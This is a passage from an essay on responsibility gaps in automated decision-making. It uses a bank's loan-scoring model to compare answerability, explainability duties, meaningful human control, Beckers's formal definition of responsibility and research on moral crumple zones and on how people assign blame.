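Kiener then imagines a self-driving car. Carol's software speeds the car up whenever its sensors detect a clear road, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Carol and Dan are both answerable because they contributed to the crash and had a duty to guard against crashes. The same goes for testers, designers and safety consultants who contributed. But Carol would not be answerable if she had only built a backup system that would have caused the crash, and Dan's settings had caused it first.

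By this standard, the developer, the manager and the officer are all answerable for the wrongful loan refusal. Kiener admits that this creates a dilemma, because it is impractical to hold everyone answerable and unjust to single people out arbitrarily. One solution is for somebody to volunteer. If a bank director announces that she will answer for every refusal, applicants can go to her without treating her unfairly. Kiener's abundance of responsibility does not depend on such announcements, since the director was already answerable along with many others.

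Someone who believes in responsibility gaps can object that none of this identifies a person to blame. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for harms, it is unclear why anyone would also need someone to blame, unless the answers reveal a fault. This is persuasive for an honest mistake, where an applicant probably wants an explanation, a correction and an apology, but less so for April. Baum and colleagues think a victim of discrimination should be able to resent someone for it and call for sanctions, and an answer from a blameless person does not give her anyone to resent or sanction.

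Kiener also asks for fairly little. When the driver was clearly not at fault, it may be enough for him to say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. A loan officer could say the same without knowing anything about the model.

### Being able to answer "Why?"

Discussions of responsibility usually concentrate on the person who acts, but Coeckelbergh argues that this person must also be able to answer the person they act on, who can reasonably ask why. A judge who lengthens a prison term because of a risk score, but cannot say what the score is based on, does not properly know what they are doing and cannot give the prisoner the reasons the prisoner is owed. Coeckelbergh points out that Aristotle's list of things a person may be ignorant of includes the instrument they are using, an item philosophers often overlook.

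The duty to explain belongs to people. A system that produces explanations is useful to the extent that it helps one person answer another, so it needs to be only as transparent as that requires. People rarely give or expect a full chain of causes. They choose what the other person needs to know, and Coeckelbergh recommends asking those affected what that is.

This duty applies before anything goes wrong. If an officer must be able to answer applicants, a bank that gives its officers only a score has already failed, even if every score is correct. This makes responsibility easier to trace later, because the bank cannot plead ignorance that it had a duty to prevent. Coeckelbergh also questions whether society should allow automation so fast that people can never question a decision in time, as in high-frequency trading, though loan decisions are rarely that urgent.

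### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven approach the gap through control instead of explanation. They hold that people remain responsible for a system that is under meaningful human control. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) summarises the two conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to a human agent's moral reasons that are relevant to the decision. Under the tracing condition, somebody must understand what the system can do and its real-world effects.

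Suppose a bank wants to refuse only people who would struggle to repay. A model that marks down reliable applicants for being born abroad does not track the bank's reason for refusing people, however accurate it is on average. The bank can partly test whether a model tracks that reason by changing only an applicant's place of birth and running the model again. Baum and colleagues note that defenders of meaningful human control think its conditions can be met without explainability, but are less optimistic about this for systems that act with no human in the loop.

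The tracing condition helps when knowledge is divided among people. In the example of the newcomers, nobody understood both the model's weakness and the bank's customers, so the condition was unmet even before the bank refused the first applicant. The bank could meet it by appointing someone to learn both and giving them the power to withdraw the model. But that person might work at head office and never meet an applicant, and the officer who does meet applicants could still be unable to answer their questions. Meaningful human control therefore does not replace Coeckelbergh's duty.

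### Beckers's definition

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, offers a definition precise enough to calculate with. Beckers wants programmers to be able to build it into AI systems, but it can be applied to people too. It takes control for granted. A person who does *a* is then responsible for an outcome *o* if they meet two conditions:

- **Causal condition:** *a* caused *o*.
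- **Epistemic condition:** the person had an alternative, *b*, and believed either that *o* was more likely if they did *a* than if they did *b*, or that *o* was equally likely but they were more likely to be a cause of it by doing *a*.

Roughly, an action causes an outcome if it is a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that together guarantee that outcome, directly or through a chain of such steps. There must also be an alternative action that would not have led to the outcome by the same route.

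In a hypothetical case, a loan officer sees a low score and can either refuse the loan at once or first check the file, which always reveals a wrong score. The score is wrong, but the officer refuses without checking, and a reliable applicant loses the loan. The wrong score and the unchecked refusal together guarantee this outcome, but the wrong score alone does not, because a check would have caught it. The officer's action therefore meets the causal condition for responsibility, and whether the officer is responsible now depends on what the officer believed.

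| Officer's belief about low scores like this one | Chance of a wrongful refusal without a check | Chance with a check | Responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% are wrong | 0.30 | 0 | Yes |
| 2% are wrong | 0.02 | 0 | Yes, to a lower degree |
| None are wrong | 0 | 0 | No |

Beckers calculates the degree of responsibility by adding the difference in the chance of the outcome to α times the difference in the chance of causing it. α is the weight of the second difference, and Beckers does not specify its value. In this case the two differences are equal for each officer. If α is 0.5, the first officer's degree of responsibility is 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.45, and the second officer's is 0.03.

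The second half of the epistemic condition deals with many hands. Suppose a loan needs the approval of two officers. Both know that the applicant is reliable, but both refuse. Each is certain that the other will refuse too, so neither thinks their own refusal changes the outcome. Only this half of the condition makes them both responsible, because each could have avoided being a cause of the outcome by approving the loan.

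Beckers prioritizes the chance of the outcome because people can reduce their chance of causing a harm while making the harm more likely. In one example, an assassin flips a switch that raises the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100% but lowers the assassin's chance of causing it from 60% to 40%. Beckers holds the assassin responsible.

The calculation uses what people actually believe, so an officer who carelessly assumes that the model is never wrong escapes responsibility, as the third officer in the table does. One can fix this weakness by applying the definition to earlier choices, such as skipping training or cancelling a test, if the person believed that this made wrongful refusals more likely. Beckers also treats responsibility as weaker than blame, which depends on further factors, such as how bad the outcome was and how much the person would have had to give up to act differently.

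### The operator as a crumple zone

If the bank assured the officer that the model was never wrong, the officer has a good excuse but may still get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them, and found that people may attribute responsibility to a human who had little control over the system's behavior. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator. An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, gives the examples of the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber car.

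This is a serious problem for the proposal to close responsibility gaps by keeping a human in the loop. Baum and colleagues see an advantage in having a person who is easy to identify as a candidate for blame. But the officer is easy to identify whether or not they understood the score, so Baum and colleagues also require that the officer receive the system's reasons. A company could keep a human in the loop without providing those reasons, and it would then have someone to blame, but its decisions would be no better.

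Keeping causal and moral responsibility apart helps protect operators. Porter and colleagues mention guidance from England's health service that tells investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it with blame. The researchers think investigators need the word to find out how a patient came to harm. An investigator can say that an officer's click caused a refusal and still conclude that the bank was at fault.

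### Whether explanations move the blame

Explanations might make it harder to hold the right people responsible. Lima and colleagues (2022) argue that when a system gives reasons for its decisions, it can look like an agent that deserves blame, which draws attention away from its developers. Telling rejected applicants that a higher income would have got them the loan could similarly make them seem to have been in control of the outcome, even if they had no way of earning more. Lima and colleagues warn that developers could exploit both impressions.

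Their later experiments give little support to the first worry. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. In the first, 209 people read about an AI system that rejected a woman's application for a software developer job. Depending on the version, the system gave no reason, gave lack of experience as the reason, or gave her gender as the reason. Participants then rated how much blame the system, its developer and the company using it deserved.

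An ordinary explanation made no significant difference to the blame the developer, the company or the system received. The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the company, but not for the system. A second study, with 406 people, described a hospital system that gave low priority to a woman with symptoms of a heart attack. The sexist explanation again increased blame for the developer. When the patient died, blame rose for all three, most clearly for the hospital.

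In these experiments, an explanation that revealed a bad reason directed blame towards people who could do something about it. Real companies are unlikely to give such a reason, so the result may seldom apply to the letters applicants receive. The first two studies also did not measure blame for an individual operator or for the rejected woman, so they leave open whether explanations shift blame onto applicants, or whether they protect officers from being blamed for decisions they had little control over.

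### What people must learn before they accept a role

Each answer to Matthias holds people responsible on different grounds, so each requires them to know different things before they start.

| Answer | What people need to know before accepting a role |
|---|---|
| Tracing to an earlier fault | Which tests and checks the role includes, what warnings already exist, and where to report new ones |
| Kiener's answerability | Which harms they must guard against, and that they may have to answer for one even if they are blameless |
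| Coeckelbergh's duty to explain | Enough about the reasons for outputs to answer the people affected, and what those people usually ask |
| Meaningful human control | What the system can do, how it affects people, and which reasons it should respond to |
| Beckers's definition | How often outputs are wrong, and how far each available alternative would reduce the risk |

Not everyone needs all the information in the table. One suitably placed person at the bank can satisfy the tracing condition of meaningful human control, but every officer who speaks to applicants needs the information Coeckelbergh describes. The developer must supply most of the information about errors, and the bank must add what it knows about its own customers. Lima and colleagues recommend keeping records at every stage, from the decision to commission a system to any later investigation. Such records would also show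 what each person had learned before acting.

An officer should also find out how much time and authority they will have. If the bank will not provide this information, the officer can turn down the role, or accept it on the written condition that a named manager answers for the model's mistakes. Many employees need the job too much to do either, so the bank should have to provide the information without being asked.
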